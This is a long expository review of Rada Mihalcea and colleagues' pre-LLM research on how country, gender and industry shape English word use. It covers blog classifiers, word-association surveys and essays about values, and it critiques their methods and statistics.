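# Rada Mihalcea's research on cultural differences in word use before large language models

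## The research question and the tools used to study it

Rada Mihalcea is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. She directs the Michigan Artificial Intelligence Lab and holds doctorates in computer science and linguistics, according to the University of Michigan's *Rada Mihalcea elected to American Academy of Arts and Sciences* (2026). Between 2016 and 2023, she and various co-authors studied how people writing in English use words differently depending on their country, gender or line of work. Most of this research came before the wide use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and relied on much simpler methods.

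Aparna Garimella, then at Michigan and later at Adobe Research, was first author of three of the main studies, and Carmen Banea, also at Michigan, co-wrote two of them. James Pennebaker of the University of Texas at Austin brought in psychology, along with a word-counting dictionary that he had helped to create. Steven Wilson and Charles Welch led the work on personal values and on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. The main studies are:

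- Garimella, Mihalcea and Pennebaker (2016), in *Identifying Cross-Cultural Differences in Word Usage*, compared how bloggers in Australia and the United States use 1,500 common words.
- Wilson, Mihalcea and colleagues (2016) compared what people in the United States and India write about their values.
- Garimella, Banea and Mihalcea (2017), in *Demographic-Aware Word Associations*, asked Americans and Indians for the first word that each of about 300 other words brought to mind.
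- Welch, Mihalcea and colleagues (2020) built word embeddings that vary with who is writing.
- Garimella, Banea and Mihalcea (2023), in *Reflection of Demographic Background on Word Usage*, extended the blog comparison to twelve countries, two genders and fifteen industries.

### From word use to world view

The 2016 paper opens with a definition from cultural psychology, in which belonging to a group means thinking and acting in the light of particular "goals, values, pictures of the world". If so, traces of those pictures should appear in everyday writing. Garimella and colleagues therefore hypothesised that differences in how two cultures use words approximate differences in how they view the world. They allowed that "culture" could mean region, gender or religion, but they measured it by country.

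They also propose using computers to study these differences. A psychologist who suspects that two groups think differently about time or bridges has to bring people into a laboratory, and has to do so again for each new idea. A computer can run the same comparison on hundreds of words, so researchers don't have to guess beforehand which ones will differ.

The second half seems to me proof enough, but the hypothesis about world view is harder to test because a collection of blogs contains no separate measure of world view to compare with the word counts.

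The method works at scale, and the studies can show that word use differs between cultures. The further claim that these differences reflect different world views rests on argument. Bloggers in India may well write about cricket more than Americans do, as Garimella and colleagues remark in the 2023 article, and that alone would change the words found near "play" even if both groups had the same idea of what playing is.

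The 2023 wording makes this gap harder to see. The paper uses "word usage" to mean people's worldview while they use a word, then measures it through nearby words, emotional tone and topics. Taken literally, that makes the hypothesis true by definition. The 2016 version is the one worth testing, because it treats usage as evidence, possibly weak, about worldview.

### The bridge experiment

Both blog papers take their motivating example from a 2003 book chapter, *Sex, Syntax, and Semantics*, in which Boroditsky, Schmidt and Phillips asked whether grammatical gender affects how people think about objects. Every noun in Spanish and German has a gender, and the articles and adjectives around it often change form to match. The gender can look arbitrary. For example, "bridge" is masculine in Spanish and feminine in German, while "key" is the other way round.

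The psychologists listed 24 objects whose names have opposite genders in Spanish and German. Native speakers of each language, all highly proficient in English, wrote down in English the first three adjectives that came to mind for each object. English does not give objects a gender, so any effect would have to carry over from the native language. English speakers who did not know the purpose of the study then rated the adjectives as masculine or feminine. The adjectives tended to match the gender of the noun in the speaker's native language. German speakers described bridges with words such as "elegant", "fragile" and "slender", while Spanish speakers used "dangerous", "sturdy" and "towering".

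The result is memorable but shaky. The full study never appeared in print, as Flint and Ivanova point out in *Testing a Distributional Account of Grammatical Gender Effects on Semantic Gender Perception* (2024). In *Key is a llave is a Schlüssel* (2014), Mickan, Schiefke and Stefanowitsch tried to reproduce the result twice, once with a word association task and once by testing whether a noun speeds up the recognition of adjectives that match its gender. Both attempts failed, and they concluded that the original finding was either a statistical fluke or a product of an undocumented detail of the procedure.

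Boroditsky later returned to the question with a larger group. Semenuks, Philips and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Grammatical Gender on Object Description*, collected English adjectives from 273 native speakers of French, German and Romanian, and analysed 68 nouns whose gender differed between those languages. They scored an adjective as masculine if participants used it relatively more often for men than for women. The overall effect was in the predicted direction but tiny. The gap between masculine and feminine nouns was about a twelfth of the gap between nouns for male and female humans. The effect was missing from the first adjective people gave and for concrete objects, the category that includes bridges, but there were only 12 such nouns, so its absence there does not prove much.

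More recent results are mixed. In *A conceptual replication of an implicit test of grammatical gender effects*, Mahajan and Durgin (2025) revisited a related 1993 study in which people had rated grammatically masculine nouns as more "potent". They publicly registered their plans in advance and chose 82 nouns largely by algorithm. German and Spanish speakers showed no such effect, whether they took the test in English or in their native language. By contrast, Fatemi, Mertins and Schroeder (2025), in *The influence of grammatical gender on cognition*, report an effect among people who speak only German. It was especially clear in the first adjective, where Semenuks and colleagues found no effect. Flint and Ivanova had 432 people choose between a masculine and a feminine adjective in their own language, and found the effect in Spanish but no significant one in German.

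These positive results come from people working in their native language. Boroditsky and colleagues had warned that such tests can show only how a language affects thinking done in that language. The stronger claim, that German speakers still think of a bridge as feminine when using English because *Brücke* is feminine, looks doubtful for everyday objects.

If the bridge effect were false, the blog studies would lose their best illustration, but their measurements would stand. Australian and American bloggers write in the same language, so grammatical gender could not explain a difference between them, and whether a program can tell their paragraphs apart does not depend on the bridge effect. Some of the support for reading word choice as a sign of how people see things would be lost. Even a solid bridge effect would have given only indirect support, since it concerns the influence of grammar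 rather than the influence of country, which the blog studies examine.

A real difference in which words appear together can have a cause other than the one under study. Williams and colleagues found in 2021 that masculine and feminine nouns in large text collections tend to occur with different adjectives. Stańczak, Du and colleagues followed this up in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (2023), and according to Flint and Ivanova, the relationship disappears once the analysis controls for what the nouns mean. In the blog studies, the obvious candidate for such a cause is topic, which the researchers chose not to balance between countries because they regard it as part of culture.

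### One model for every speaker

NLP researchers had traditionally pooled text from everyone and trained a single model on it, which Garimella and colleagues in 2017 called a "one-size-fits-all" approach. Such a model represents "wicked" the same way for every speaker, so it can miss regional differences in meaning. In 2014, Bamman and colleagues used social media posts to train a model that took account of the writer's US state. In that model, the word closest to "wicked" was "evil" in Kansas and "super" in Massachusetts.

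In 2009, Paul and Girju compared countries using forums and blogs about Singapore, India and the United Kingdom. According to Garimella and colleagues, the tourists' forums mostly yielded practical facts about climate, law and language, while cultural differences appeared in locals' blogs on subjects such as fashion, pets, religion and health. Other researchers had used information about writers to improve particular tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. The 2016 paper differed by analyzing individual words and applying the same test to each of 1,500 words.

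In their 2022 survey, *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues call it unjustified to assume that English carries a single set of worldviews. They cite Paul and Girju, as well as the 2016 values study by Wilson and colleagues. Mihalcea applied the same concern to AI in a 2025 paper on the narrow range of people it serves.

### Four tools

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to predict a label. For example, researchers might collect 1,000 paragraphs containing the word "store", half by Australians and half by Americans. They give the program 900 of them, labelled by country, and it finds patterns, perhaps that "online" nearby makes an Australian author a little more likely. It then predicts the country for the remaining 100. Guessing would get about 50 right, which is the baseline. A score of 60 would suggest that Australians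 and Americans use the word differently, or at least use it alongside different words. With twelve equally represented countries, the baseline would be only about 8%.

The 2016 classifier, AdaBoost, combines many simple rules, each based on one feature of the paragraph. It trains each new rule with more weight on the examples that earlier rules got wrong, then classifies the paragraph by a weighted vote of all the rules.

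If one Australian blogger mentions her alpacas in every post, the program can learn that alpacas mean Australia, and will then do well on her other posts without having learned anything about Australians. Garimella and colleagues guarded against this in their cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, with no blogger in more than one, then trained the program on nine parts and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until every part had served as the test. The program was therefore always tested on writers whose posts were not in its training data.

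A topic model finds sets of words that tend to occur together. The version in these studies, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The chance of meeting a given word in a text is then

P(word | text) = Σ P(word | topic) × P(topic | text),

where the sum runs over all the topics. Take "teach". In the 2016 data one topic included "teachers", "education" and "curriculum", and another included "life", "friends" and "work". If a paragraph is 70% the first topic and 30% the second, the first one dominates it, and the researchers can count which topic dominates more often in each country. The program supplies only the word lists. People read them and add labels such as "academics" or "life", so a neat label partly reflects the reader's judgement.

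Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is the dictionary Pennebaker helped create. Its 2001 version sorts about 2,200 words and word stems into some 70 categories, many of them psychological, and the researchers compute the share of a text's words that falls into each. In "I was so happy that my sister called", one word in eight expresses positive emotion and one in eight refers to family, so each category scores 12.5%. The counting is transparent, but it ignores context. If the dictionary lists "wicked" as a negative word, for example, the word will count as negative even when someone in Massachusetts uses it in a compliment.

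A word embedding is a list of numbers that captures some of that context, because it is computed from the words that surround a word in real text. The skip-gram method, which the 2017 study builds on, adjusts each word's numbers to predict its neighbours as well as possible. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar numbers. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings are long, but this invented example uses two numbers per word. Let "evil" be (1, 0) and "super" be (0, 1). If "wicked" is (0.9, 0.1) in Kansas, its cosine with "evil" is 0.99 and with "super" 0.11. If it is (0.2, 0.9) in Massachusetts, the cosines are 0.22 and 0.98. Each group needs enough text of its own, since the numbers for a word it seldom writes depend a good deal on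 chance.

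## Blog studies: guessing a writer's group from the use of one word

In the 2016 study, Garimella and colleagues gave a program a paragraph containing a particular word and had it predict whether the writer was Australian or American. If the program did better than chance, they concluded that Australians and Americans use that word differently.

The text came from Google Blogger, where users can state their country in a profile. The researchers collected about 320,000 posts from 469 Australian profiles and 471,000 posts from 374 American ones. They picked 1,500 of the most frequent words to test: 500 nouns, 500 verbs, 250 adjectives and 250 adverbs.

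### One word through the procedure

"Teach" was one of the verbs. The researchers gathered paragraphs that contained it in any form, such as "taught" or "teaches", dropped those with fewer than ten words, and kept at most 100 words on either side of the target. They took equal numbers of examples from each country and from each year between 2011 and 2014, so that a single event such as the Olympics would not tilt the sample. They then described each paragraph with four types of features:

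- Local features are the target word, the three words on each side of it, their parts of speech, and the nearest nouns and verbs.
- Contextual features are the words that most often appear in the wider paragraph, up to ten for each country.
- Sociolinguistic features are the shares of words that fall into the categories of LIWC and three other dictionaries, which cover positive and negative language, morality and emotion.
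- Syntactic features are grammatical links, such as who is teaching and what they teach.

The AdaBoost classifier, trained on some bloggers' writing, predicted the country of other bloggers. With all the features, it was right for 62.66% of the "teach" paragraphs. It was almost as accurate with contextual features alone (61.69%) or sociolinguistic features alone (59.88%). Local features alone gave 52.72% and syntactic features alone 51.18%, little better than chance. A topic model then sorted the paragraphs into ten topics. The academic topic was most often dominant in the Australian paragraphs, and the topic of life and friends was most often dominant in the American ones.

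Across the 1,500 words, average accuracy was 58.36% against a baseline of 50%, and 1,210 words scored significantly above chance. Contextual features alone averaged 58.25% and sociolinguistic features 57.47%, while local features (48.91%) and syntactic features (47.14%) fell below the baseline. So nearly all of the signal comes from the rest of the paragraph rather than from the words right beside the target word, where differences in how people use a word like "teach" might appear.

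The researchers looked more closely at the 100 words with the strongest results, 25 from each part of speech. Accuracy on these averaged 65.45%, though some of that is probably luck, since they chose the words for their high scores. Even for these words, the two countries' topics overlapped a good deal, with a rank correlation of 0.63 (1 would mean the same order of frequency in both countries).

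### Twelve countries, two genders and fifteen industries

In the 2023 article, Garimella and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 500 target words for each comparison. They dropped the syntactic features, widened the local window to five words on each side, and added the mix of topics in a paragraph as a feature. They replaced AdaBoost with Naive Bayes, a simpler classifier that treats each feature as separate evidence and multiplies the probabilities.

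| What the program predicts | Baseline | All features | Topics from five words on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country (12) | 8.33% | 17.00% | about 28% |
| Gender (2) | 49.96% | 70.12% | about 53% |
| Industry (the 4 largest) | 25.06% | 40.38% | about 57% |
| Industry (15) | 6.78% | 13.93% | about 33% |

The program beat the baseline for every target word. For country, the gain ranged from 4.1 percentage points for "hand" to 11.71 for "Monday". This is good evidence that the differences are widespread, but they are also weak. With all the features, the program identified the country twice as often as chance would, but still got five out of six paragraphs wrong.

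### Topic or meaning?

If more of the Australian bloggers were schoolteachers, "curriculum" and "education" would appear more often near "teach", just as an interest in cricket could change the words near "play". The program would then be good at guessing a blogger's country even if bloggers in both countries meant the same thing by "teach".

Matching the topics across countries would have reduced this problem, but the researchers counted topics as part of culture, and gave a possible Australian interest in water sports as an example. That is reasonable for a study of culture in general, but it means that a high score could come from a difference in either meaning or interests.

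In 2023 they argued that country differences do involve meaning. For country and industry, topics taken from just five words on each side of the target predicted the group better than topics taken from 100. For gender, the longer window worked better, with accuracy rising from 53% to 71% as the window grew. They concluded that men and women talk about different things, whereas people in different countries and industries use the word itself in different senses. They state that this assumes topics from such a short window must reflect the meaning of the target word and not the general subject. But in "the match starts on Monday after lunch", the words near "Monday" reveal the subject, even though "Monday" has its usual meaning.

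There is also something odd about the result. For country, the nearby words themselves gave an accuracy of 16%, while topics computed from those same words gave 27% or 28%. The program works out the topics from the words, so the topics can't contain any information about the writer's country that the words lack. In the notation of information theory, if W is the nearby words, T the topic mix computed from them and C the country, then

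I(C; T) ≤ I(C; W),

where I measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. An ideal classifier would therefore do at least as well with the words.

The most likely explanation is that Naive Bayes isn't ideal. It may work better with ten numbers than with thousands of different words, most of which don't appear in any given paragraph. If so, the jump to 28% comes from a more convenient format and isn't evidence about meaning. The short-window topics may also pick up something incidental, such as how many words are left after the program removes very common ones. The gender result counts against a general fault of this kind, because the same topics barely beat chance there. The 28% shows that something near the target word differs between countries, but identifying it would require further tests.

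A more direct test is to have people read the examples and record which sense of the word each writer intended. Garimella and Mihalcea did this for gender in *Zooming in on Gender Differences in Social Media* (2016). They labelled 100 uses of each of 12 words with dictionary senses, and the frequencies of those senses among men and women had a correlation of 0.94. They also compared words that have several dictionary senses with words that have only one. Accuracy in guessing the writer's gender was about 57.5% for both, against baselines of about 54%, even though men and women cannot choose different senses of a word that has only one. They concluded that the differences were "not due to distinct word meanings". Their companion article, *What Men Say, What Women Hear* (Mihalcea and Garimella, 2016), reported the same finding with more examples per word, and listed subject area, cultural background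 and age as factors they still had to control for.

Men and women used "party", one of the 12 words, in a similar mix of senses. Yet in the 2023 article, the main topic for "party" is birthdays and families among women and elections among men. The two studies used different collections of blogs, so their results needn't match, but the contrast suggests that a topic label can make a modest difference look like a difference in meaning. Such a hand-labelled check is most needed for the claim about meaning when the groups are countries, but the blog studies don't include one.

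The results for "quite" show that the topic objection doesn't explain everything either. Of the 20 sample words listed in 2016, "quite" had the highest accuracy, at 73.56%, but its main topic was the same in both countries. This comparison is coarse, because the topic model found only two topics for "quite" and the same one could come first by very different margins. Sociolinguistic features alone scored 73.49%, which suggests that the program was detecting the tone or style of the whole paragraph. "Quite good" often means "fairly good" to an Australian and "very good" to an American, but these features would struggle to detect that difference because the phrase looks the same either way.

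### Few bloggers, many paragraphs

The 2016 significance tests treat every paragraph as independent evidence, but paragraphs by the same person tend to resemble each other. The average word had about 7,000 paragraphs, and there were only 843 bloggers, so each blogger supplied at least eight on average, and prolific ones presumably many more. Using each blogger's paragraphs only for training or only for testing stops the program from improving its results by recognising individuals, but it doesn't make the paragraphs independent.

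By a rough calculation, a word would need an accuracy of about 52% to count as significant if the 7,000 paragraphs were independent. If each blogger's paragraphs were either all classified correctly or all classified incorrectly, the effective sample would shrink to 843 and the threshold would rise to about 55%. The average word would still pass, so the main finding probably holds, but the count of 1,210 words is likely too high.

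Some of the scores below 50% also suggest that a few bloggers strongly influenced the results. With syntactic features alone, the program got only 33.07% right for "economic". Random guessing would score about 50%, and bad luck could hardly lower that to 33% over a large number of independent paragraphs. A score that low could occur if a handful of writers supplied many of the examples, because a pattern learned from some of them might give wrong answers for the others. Softball also appears in the main Australian topics for both "usually" and "certainly", which seems more likely to come from a few devoted sports bloggers than from a national habit. The 2023 study handled this more carefully, limiting each blogger to 100 posts and favouring those who had contributed least.

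Two of the 2016 sample words, "color" and "store", may owe their scores to differences between Australian and American English that have little to do with world view. Australians normally write "colour", so those who write "color" are probably an unusual group, or are writing about web design, where American spelling is standard. The main Australian topic for "color" includes "design" and "background". Australians usually buy their groceries at a "shop" or "supermarket", which may be why "store" appears mostly with online sales in Australia and with groceries in the United States.

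### Is American usage typical?

In 2016 the researchers also compared each country with a mix of ten others, using the 100 strongest words. The program picked out Australian paragraphs 64.23% of the time but American ones only 54.89%. The researchers inferred that American usage is closer to "typical" English, at least among these countries. The result is surprising because most of the others share Australia's British-style spelling, and it may partly reflect which Australians were in the sample.

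The figures in the 2023 article that appear to support the finding reflect how often the program chose each country's label more than how people there used the word. The program correctly identified 48% of paragraphs from Singapore and only 3% of those from the United States, and the researchers called Singapore's usage the most distinct and American usage the most generic. But the program also labelled paragraphs from many other countries as Singaporean. If it gave that label to 48% of Singapore's paragraphs and 25% of everyone else's, for example, only about 15% of its "Singapore" labels would be correct. It rarely predicted the United States at all, which would produce a low score there whatever Americans wrote.

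The article's correlations avoid this problem. For the 30 words with the strongest country differences, the researchers measured how similar the topics around those words were in each pair of countries. Australia and New Zealand were the most similar, with a correlation of 0.89, followed by Australia and the United Kingdom at 0.81. The correlation was 0.63 for India and Pakistan and −0.57 for New Zealand and Pakistan. Each country's eleven correlations average 0.32 for both the United States and Australia, and 0.34 for Canada, the highest average. On this measure, American usage is no more typical than Australian usage, and Pakistan's usage differs from that of the other countries far more than Singapore's does.

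Many of these numbers make cultural sense, but India correlates slightly more strongly with Nigeria (0.66) than with Pakistan. One possible reason is the kind of blog people write. The main topic around "Wednesday" was companies and shares in India, politics in Nigeria and Pakistan, and friends in the United States. Perhaps English-language blogs in the first three countries are more often about news and business, while American ones are more often personal diaries.

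Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, describe a 2006 study by Herring and Paolillo, who found the usual differences between men's and women's blogs. The differences disappeared when they compared only blogs of the same type, either diaries or link-sharing blogs. But a 2011 study cited by Garimella and Mihalcea found gender differences after controlling for topic, so the question isn't settled even for gender. Blog type could also explain the differences between countries, and nobody can rule that out without sorting the blogs by type.

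### Country as a stand-in for culture

The blog studies group bloggers by the country in their profiles, so a British person blogging from Singapore would presumably count as Singaporean. Using country as a stand-in for culture is common. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, surveyed 127 publications and found that most relied on standard languages or national borders. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, found that 36% of 57 papers used nationality, and that many researchers admitted this was a weakness because borders are political and people within them differ. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, raise the same objection to tests of cultural knowledge in AI. They point out that anthropologists see culture as something people act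 out and argue over, which a list of national traits can't capture.

Most of this criticism concerns efforts to make AI systems handle culture better. The blog studies have a different aim, so Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CULTUREMINE*, left the 2016 paper out of their survey, although they called it valuable. Comparing averages can reveal a real gap between two countries however varied each country is. That variety is a bigger problem for the sample, because 374 American bloggers may represent some parts of American life and miss others. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* recommends treating measures such as nationality as "partial windows" on culture, which seems a fair way to read these results.

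The researchers compared only English speakers so that translation errors wouldn't distort the comparison. This works well for Australia and the United States, but in 2023 they added countries such as India, Pakistan and the Philippines, where many people mainly use other languages. People there who blog in English may differ from their neighbours in education, job or readership. The researchers also discarded posts in which more than a quarter of the words were not English. That would remove much of the writing that mixes English with other languages, and such mixing is a distinctive way of using English words.

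### Holding the topic fixed

Caplan, Chakraborty and Goldwasser (2026), in *SPLITS! Flexible Sociocultural Linguistic Investigation at Scale*, built a collection of texts that separates topic from group. It contains 9.7 million Reddit posts, sorted into 89 topics and six groups: Black users, Jewish users, Catholic users, Hindu, Sikh or Jain users, teachers, and construction workers. They identified members by their activity in forums that almost only that group uses, such as one for Catholic dating, then collected those people's posts from all over the site. They confirmed that the most active members were also more likely to write things like "I'm Catholic". They left out Korean users because that group failed this check.

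With this collection, a researcher can compare two groups discussing the same subject. The program ranks all their posts on that subject by how well they match a list of words, then calculates

lift = (group's share of the top-ranked posts) ÷ (group's share of all the posts).

A lift above 1 means the group favours those words. For example, Jewish users discussing healthcare used words about prevention and early detection more than Catholic users did. This is closer to the kind of difference the blog studies were designed to find, because both groups are discussing healthcare but emphasise different aspects of it. Caplan and colleagues also score how obvious each finding is, because the differences with the highest lift tend to be the least surprising, such as Catholics mentioning the Pope.

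Their figures also show how much topic can matter. They counted posts containing features of African American Vernacular English. Among Black users, the share was 3.16% in posts about hip-hop, roughly ten times the 0.33% in posts about professional subjects. Other users' share in posts about hip-hop was 2.00%, so the difference between groups on that topic was only about 1.6 times. If Australian and American blogs cover even moderately different subjects, that alone could produce a gap of the size found in 2016.

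The method also has weaknesses. People who are active in a Catholic forum may not write like other Catholics, and within a topic as broad as healthcare, one group may include more nurses. None of the six groups is a country, so the collection can't answer the original question. The equivalent test for "teach" would compare Australians and Americans only in posts about schools. If the program could still distinguish them, that would be much stronger evidence of a different view of teaching than the original 62.66%.

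## Survey studies: word associations and essays about values

Another way to hold the subject fixed is to ask people directly. If a survey gives everyone the word "health" and asks for the first word that comes to mind, an Indian and an American can't differ merely because one chose to write about hospitals and the other about jogging. Durstewitz (2026) argues in *Concept Representations in Vector Space* that a standard prompt keeps the context, purpose and register the same, so any remaining variation is easier to attribute to how people think of the concept. The drawback is that people normally see words in sentences, and without one they have to decide for themselves whether "range" refers to prices or mountains.

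### The 2017 word association survey

Garimella and colleagues ran their survey in English on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They drew 286 stimulus words from three partly overlapping lists:

- The standard list consists of emotionally neutral words that Kent and Rosanoff published in 1910. The survey used 99 of the 100, having misspelled "foot" as "food".
- The culture list contains the 100 words that the researchers' blog classifier found most different between India and the United States.
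- The gender list contains the 100 words it found most different between men and women.

Each questionnaire had about 50 words and four check questions, such as the colour of the sky, to catch anyone who wasn't reading. The researchers collected 228,800 responses, from 400 people per country for each word, and 176,097 remained after they removed spam. They also report an average of 752 remaining responses per word, which would total about 215,000, so one of these figures is probably wrong. The researchers then kept equal numbers of Indian women, Indian men, American women and American men, which left between 432 and 492 responses per word.

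These are the three most common answers to four of the words:

| Stimulus word | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| health | wealth, good, fitness | good, sick, care |
| admit | hospital, card, accept | guilt, one, confess |
| range | price, rover, wide | gun, distance, rover |
| cheese | pizza, butter, bread | cracker, swiss, cheddar |

Some Indian respondents who answered "wealth" for "health" may have been completing the proverb "Health is wealth". Indian students need an "admit card" to sit an exam, while Americans know "admit one" from cinema tickets. "Range" seems to bring different senses to mind in the two countries, although Americans also know what a price range is. For "bath", men mostly answered "water", American women "bubble" and Indian women "soap". American men often completed a phrase, answering "Kane" for "citizen" or "lion" for "mountain". Respondents to the survey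 don't choose the subject, but their answers may still reflect a familiar phrase or product and reveal little about how they think of health or baths.

To measure agreement, the researchers compared each person's answer with the most common answer among the other respondents from the same country. Across all the words, Indians matched the top Indian answer 18% of the time, and Americans matched the top American answer 25% of the time. Indians matched the top American answer 14% of the time, and Americans matched the top Indian answer 16% of the time. All four figures are low because answers varied widely. The average word drew 72 different responses in India and 57 in the United States.

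The gap looks much larger if a match with any of the ten most common answers counts, with agreement of 78% and 81% within countries and 50% and 56% between them. But the same measure shows a gap of about 20 percentage points between men and women. From 50 answers, a gap that size would let even a crude rule tell men from women about nine times out of ten, but the researchers' own attempt barely beat chance. The way they counted top-ten matches probably inflates agreement within a group, so the figures for the top answer are more reliable.

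### How small differences add up to 94%

To guess a person's group, the researchers first used 80% of the respondents to work out how often each group gave each answer. For each person in the remaining 20%, they counted every answer as a vote for the group that gave it more often. If Indians answered "sun" to "yellow" more often than Americans, for example, that answer was a vote for India. They then assigned the person to the group with the most votes. This method picked the right country for 94% of people, but the right gender for only 56% using all the words and 60% using the standard list.

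A score of 94% might suggest that Indians and Americans have hardly an association in common, but it describes a person's whole set of answers. Suppose each answer points to the right country with probability p, independently of the others. Over n answers, the majority is right with probability

P(correct) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If a coin toss settles ties, 50 answers with p = 0.55 give 76%, and p = 0.61 gives 94%. An answer that favours the right country about three times in five is therefore enough. For gender, a p of 0.51 or 0.52 would produce the reported scores. These values are only a guide, because one person's answers aren't independent and some people may have filled in several questionnaires.

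By this estimate, one word association indicates a person's country about as well as one paragraph did in the 2016 blog study, where the classifier was right 58% of the time. The comparison is loose because the blog study compared Americans with Australians.

The researchers had picked the culture list because Indian and American bloggers used those words differently, so that choice could explain a high score. But the rule was also right 94% of the time on the standard list, whose words Kent and Rosanoff had chosen a century earlier for another purpose.

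The words picked from blogs seem to add little to the gap between the two countries. Americans gave the top American answer nine points more often than the top Indian one, both on the standard list and on all the words. Indians favored their own top answer by five points on the standard list and four on all the words. This is weak evidence because the paper gives no separate figures for the culture list, but it fits the suspicion that many of the blog differences came from subject matter. If they had come from different associations, adding those words should have widened the gap.

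### Are associations mostly shared?

In 1961 the psychologist Mark Rosenzweig compared the most common answers to the Kent and Rosanoff words in English, French, German and Italian, and concluded that speakers of the four languages made very similar associations. According to figures reprinted in Parisi's *Italian Word Association Norms* (1966), the top answers agreed for between 39% and 48% of words, depending on the pair of languages. Garimella and colleagues pointed out that all four groups were West European and that the comparison depended on translating the answers. Partly for these reasons, they chose India and the United States and ran the whole survey in English.

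The two results are closer than they look, because Rosenzweig compared only the top answers, while the 94% is based on everything people wrote. The 2017 paper doesn't report how often the two countries' top answers coincided, but its other figures allow a rough guess. On the standard list, Indians gave the top Indian answer 23% of the time and the top American answer 18% of the time. The second most common answer to a word averaged about 11%. If the countries never shared a top answer, Indians could hardly have given the American one more than 11% of the time. So the countries must have shared a top answer for many words, perhaps about half, which is close to Rosenzweig's figures.

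Parisi's Italian students gave the same top answer as an older Italian sample for only 66% of words, and the same as a French sample for 64%. The comparison with the older Italian sample is imperfect because its answers came from a more varied group and were available only in English translation, but it suggests that samples from one country can differ about as much as samples from two. In *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*, Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues (2026) compared German associations with those in other languages and found both shared and language-specific patterns.

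Age can affect word associations as much as language does. Hirsh and Tree (2000) found in *Word association norms for two cohorts of British adults* that people aged 21 to 30 and people aged 66 to 81 had the same most common answer for only 36 of 90 words (40%). Fitzpatrick, Playfoot and colleagues also found systematic differences between two age groups in *Establishing the reliability of word association*, and warned against judging people's answers by norms from a different population.

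The 2017 survey asked for people's ages, but the researchers balanced the answers only by country and gender. If the Indian respondents were younger, age could account for part of the 94%. Durstewitz found that differences in age correlated with differences in associations for 10 of 25 social and political words, with correlations of about 0.20 at most. Small effects of age could still add up over 50 answers, as small effects of country do.

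### Essays about values

In *Disentangling Topic Models*, Wilson, Mihalcea and colleagues (2016) separated the effects of country from those of age and gender. They asked Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India to write for at least six minutes about the "central and most important values that guide your life". The workers also wrote a second essay about what they had done in the past week. After removing essays that were very short, copied or off topic, the researchers kept 551 people from each country.

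Psychologists more often measure values by asking people to rate items on a fixed list. Wilson (2019), in *Natural Language Processing for Personal Values and Human Activities*, found that values drawn from people's own writing had more links to the activities they described than questionnaire scores did. The comparison somewhat favored the values drawn from writing, because the activities came from the same person's writing and that person's style could affect both.

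To find the values, the researchers used the Meaning Extraction Method, a kind of topic model that Chung and Pennebaker introduced in 2008. It works in four steps:

1. A program reduces words to their dictionary forms, then drops grammatical words such as "the" and any word that appears in fewer than 5% of the essays.
2. For each essay, it records whether each remaining word appears, ignoring how often.
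3. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same essays. A further adjustment, called varimax rotation, makes the groups easier to interpret.
4. Each word receives a loading, which measures how strongly it goes with a group. A word with a loading of at least 0.20 joins that theme, and one below −0.20 counts against it.

The researchers kept 15 value themes because that number gave the clearest groups, and they named the themes themselves. The theme "Respect others", for example, includes the words "people", "respect", "care" and "treat".

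An essay's score for a theme is the share of its words that belong to the theme, minus the share that count against it. The researchers divided this by the average for all the essays, so that a typical essay scores 1. For each theme, they then fitted the equation

score = β₀ + β₁ × country + β₂ × gender + β₃ × age + ε.

Country is 0 for the United States and 1 for India, gender is 0 for men and 1 for women, and age goes up by one for roughly every ten years. The last term, ε, is what the other terms don't explain. If β₁ were 0.15 for optimism, the model would predict that an Indian writer uses more optimism words than an American of the same gender and age, by 15% of the average rate.

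This separation matters because women made up 63% of the American writers but only 35% of the Indian ones. Women wrote more about family, so a plain comparison of the countries could have made family look like an American value. After accounting for gender and age, Americans wrote more about hard work and respect for others, while Indians wrote more about problem solving, following rules, principles and optimism.

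The difference in the "Principles" theme may come partly from the essay prompt. The words "important", "guide" and "central" belong to the theme and also appear in the prompt, so perhaps Indian writers were more inclined to begin by restating the question. People given the same prompt write on the same subject, but they can still differ in how they think an essay should answer it.

Wilson and colleagues also looked for links between the 15 value themes and 21 themes from the essays about the past week. Americans who wrote about hard work as a value also tended to write about doing chores, while Indians who wrote about it tended to write about leisure at home and themes that included television and news. Only one link held within each country: people who wrote about family as a value also tended to write about child care. They concluded that culture has a significant effect on the links between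 values and behaviour.

That conclusion is less certain than the differences in the themes. Each country has 315 possible pairs, so about 16 would pass a 5% threshold by chance even if none were related. The researchers shuffled the scores 10,000 times to correct for this, but they describe taking their cut-off from all the shuffled correlations together, which would still leave each unrelated pair a 5% chance of passing. Chance links would rarely appear in both countries, so noise would also produce a list of mostly unshared links. To show that culture changes a link, the researchers would need to test whether the correlation differs between the countries.

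They also applied the value themes to 69,000 blog posts from each country. A set of Christian words such as "jesus" and "saint" was linked to the same three value themes in both countries: religion, honesty and experiences. The two countries may therefore share some links after all, and these may be easier to detect with more text.

### Who answered the surveys

Mechanical Turk made it easy to compare the United States and India. According to *Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (2010), about 50% of its workers lived in the United States and 40% in India, and a larger share of the Indian workers relied on it as a main source of income. *Who are the Crowdworkers?* (2010) describes a significant population of young, well-educated Indian workers.

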